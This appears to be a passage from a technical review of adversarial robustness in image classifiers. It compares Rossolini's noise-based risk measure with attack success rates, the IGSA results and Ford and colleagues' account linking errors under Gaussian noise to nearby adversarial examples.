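This account also fits Rossolini's finding that, at $\kappa=5$, the high-risk images were mostly ones the model had classified with low confidence. High-confidence images became high-risk in large numbers only at about $\kappa=50$. Rossolini suggests that confidence could help identify inputs at risk from noise. Low confidence usually means that the boundary is close, so low-confidence images would be the first to fail under almost any perturbation.

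### How far the reference value is from noise

Rossolini chooses $\kappa = d^{1/4}$ by comparing lengths. The noise $z$ has length $\sqrt d$ and the shift $\kappa v$ has length $\kappa$, so the noise dominates when $\kappa$ is far below $\sqrt d$. At $\kappa = d^{1/4}$, the mean cosine is about $d^{-1/4}$, which is small but not zero. Rossolini says that this value is not meant to be optimal or universal, and that the conclusions depend on the general behaviour at low $\kappa$.

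Comparing total lengths understates the shift, because nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to $v$. Along $v$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in any number of dimensions, so a $\kappa$ of 20 moves the samples by 20 standard deviations. Uniform noise would land as close to $v$ as a typical sample at $\kappa=d^{1/4}$ about once in $10^{86}$ draws. An angle of 87° is unusually small in this space, where random directions stay within a fraction of a degree of 90°.

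The reference value also grows relative to the noise as images get larger, because it increases with $d$ while the standard deviation along $v$ does not. A $\kappa$ of 1 or 2 would stay comparable to the noise at any resolution.

Rossolini also offers an empirical check, the rank correlation across images between the risk at a given $\kappa$ and the risk under uniform noise. The correlation is strong at $\kappa=2$ and weaker at $\kappa=10$. At $\kappa=d^{1/4}$ it is still fairly high but starting to fall quickly. However, a high rank correlation shows only that the same images tend to be vulnerable under both distributions. If $\rho$ were equal for all images, the flat-boundary formula would rank them identically at every $\kappa$, even where the risk is near 1 under one distribution and near 0 under the other.

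Anyone who wants to know the error rate under uniform noise can measure it directly, by running the model on noisy copies of the input. This fails only when errors are too rare to count. In that case, samples that lean toward an attack direction can help, provided that the estimate corrects for the lean. Each misclassified sample then counts as

$$e^{\kappa^2/2-\kappa\,v\cdot\xi}$$

errors instead of one, which is the ratio between the density of $\xi$ under pure noise and under $N(\kappa v,I)$. At $\kappa=20$, a typical sample counts as $e^{-200}$. Rossolini's risk gives every error full weight, so it cannot be read as a probability of failure in ordinary noise.

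### Scoring an attack by what it optimizes

DN samples from the same family of distributions that defines the risk, which partly explains its high scores. These scores show that the optimization works, but testing whether the resulting perturbations reveal more about a model's safety requires a measure that DN does not optimize.

DN's attack only approximates its own risk measure, because the risk counts errors while the attack averages gradients of the loss. A few samples with very high loss can dominate this average, as in attacks on smoothed classifiers, and SmoothAdv's objective would probably follow the risk more closely. Differentiating the risk itself isn't practical here because it would require the value-based formula, and with ten samples that formula would give a direction whose cosine similarity to the correct one is below 0.01.

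In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge attacks more practically, by whether an adversarial image still produces the chosen wrong label after ordinary processing. Their attack, IGSA, draws noise around the current adversarial point, moves each sample to where the attack works less well, and then improves the perturbation at those places. The reported success rates are for a vision transformer with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

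| Attack | After blurring | After JPEG compression | After a 10° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 9.3% | 17.2% | 6.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 67.4% | 79.6% | 30.9% |
| PGN | 72.6% | 70.9% | 65.8% |
| PGD with EOT | 87.6% | 89.2% | 70.9% |
| IGSA | 92.2% | 91.9% | 85.3% |

Most of the attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time on unprocessed images. PGD's perturbations are therefore fragile by this measure too, and momentum again helps greatly. But PGN does much better here than in Rossolini's tests, probably because the disturbances act on the finished adversarial image, where PGN searches for flatness. The attacks' ranking also varies by network. On a VGG19, 43.8% of PGD's images survived rotation, compared with 27.1% of PGN's.

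Zhang and colleagues test whether an adversarial image still works after a disturbance, which matters to an attacker. A safety engineer would instead want to know whether the disturbance alone could cause the error.

### Does adversarial success say anything about noise?

The best-known case for a connection is *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). It starts from the flat boundary again. If a share $\mu$ of noisy copies with smoothing width $\sigma$ end up on the wrong side, the boundary must be at a distance of

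$$\Delta=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. For a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far. A model that makes even occasional errors in noise should therefore have adversarial examples close to the original, and its decision boundary need not be irregular.

Ford and colleagues tested this on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which the model erred 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. In one ImageNet example with $\sigma=0.08$, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any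 wrong label found an error at 0.024, so a prediction based on the error rate for one class can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any class.

They also cite a theorem that, for any classifier, if the error rate $\mu$ in Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images are within a distance $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem bounds distances from the noisy images, but an attack usually starts from the clean image.

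Ford and colleagues disagree with Rossolini less than it seems, because they consider noise of different sizes. Suppose a 224×224 image lies at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.2 from a flat decision boundary. An $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 1 succeeds easily. Random noise of the same total length has a $\sigma$ of only 0.0026, which puts the boundary 78 standard deviations away, so the noise will almost never cross it. With $\sigma=0.1$, the boundary is two standard deviations away and the model errs on 2.3% of noisy copies, but the copies are then at a distance of about 39 from the original. The success of an attack is therefore almost no help in predicting errors under noise of the same size, but the distance to the nearest adversarial example can predict errors under much larger noise.

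*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) had already connected the two extremes by studying semi-random noise, where the attacker is confined to a random subspace. Its bounds run from the worst case to the purely random case as the dimension $m$ of the subspace shrinks. If the boundary is flat, the unit vector pointing toward it has a projection of length about $\sqrt{m/d}$ onto the subspace, so the attacker must go about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the shortest distance to reach the boundary. Curvature changes these distances, and the bounds take it into account.

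Training experiments give further evidence that robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are connected. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy images, and that training on noisy images made them moderately more robust to attacks. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, saw a larger effect on a fully controlled artificial visual task. Restricting adversarial examples to images that the task could produce removed 90% of the errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors were mostly close to the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images hard to classify.

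The connection did not hold for an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its decision boundary being far from flat. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy from about 85% to 55% on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe change in contrast, and it had a similar effect on images with fog.

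A noise test can still expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only hidden their gradients, including JPEG compression, pixel deflection, and random resizing and padding. None improved the network's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. The test uses no attack or gradients, so a defence cannot pass it by making an optimizer fail.

Some researchers avoid choosing between the worst case and the average by asking for robustness to most perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains models this way and reports a better balance between accuracy and robustness, with much less computation than adversarial training. But what counts as "most" depends on the chosen distribution of perturbations. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) therefore looks for a conservative estimate of the risk when the true distribution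 is unknown.

Rossolini's measure uses a distribution that depends on the attack, so its value is not a property of the network alone. The same ResNet-50 has a risk of 0.178 with DN and 0.031 with PGD. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises a similar objection to ordinary attack tests, arguing that ranking models by how often an attack fails may not reflect their true order. It also notes that researchers have never agreed on which measure represents robustness.

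Another approach takes the unsafe directions from the data instead of from an attack. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) treats the directions from an image toward training images of other classes as unsafe, and scores a perturbation by how closely it aligns with them. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in saturation can get different scores even if they have the same largest change to any pixel value. As in DN, direction matters as well as size, but the score does not depend on which attack the evaluator ran.
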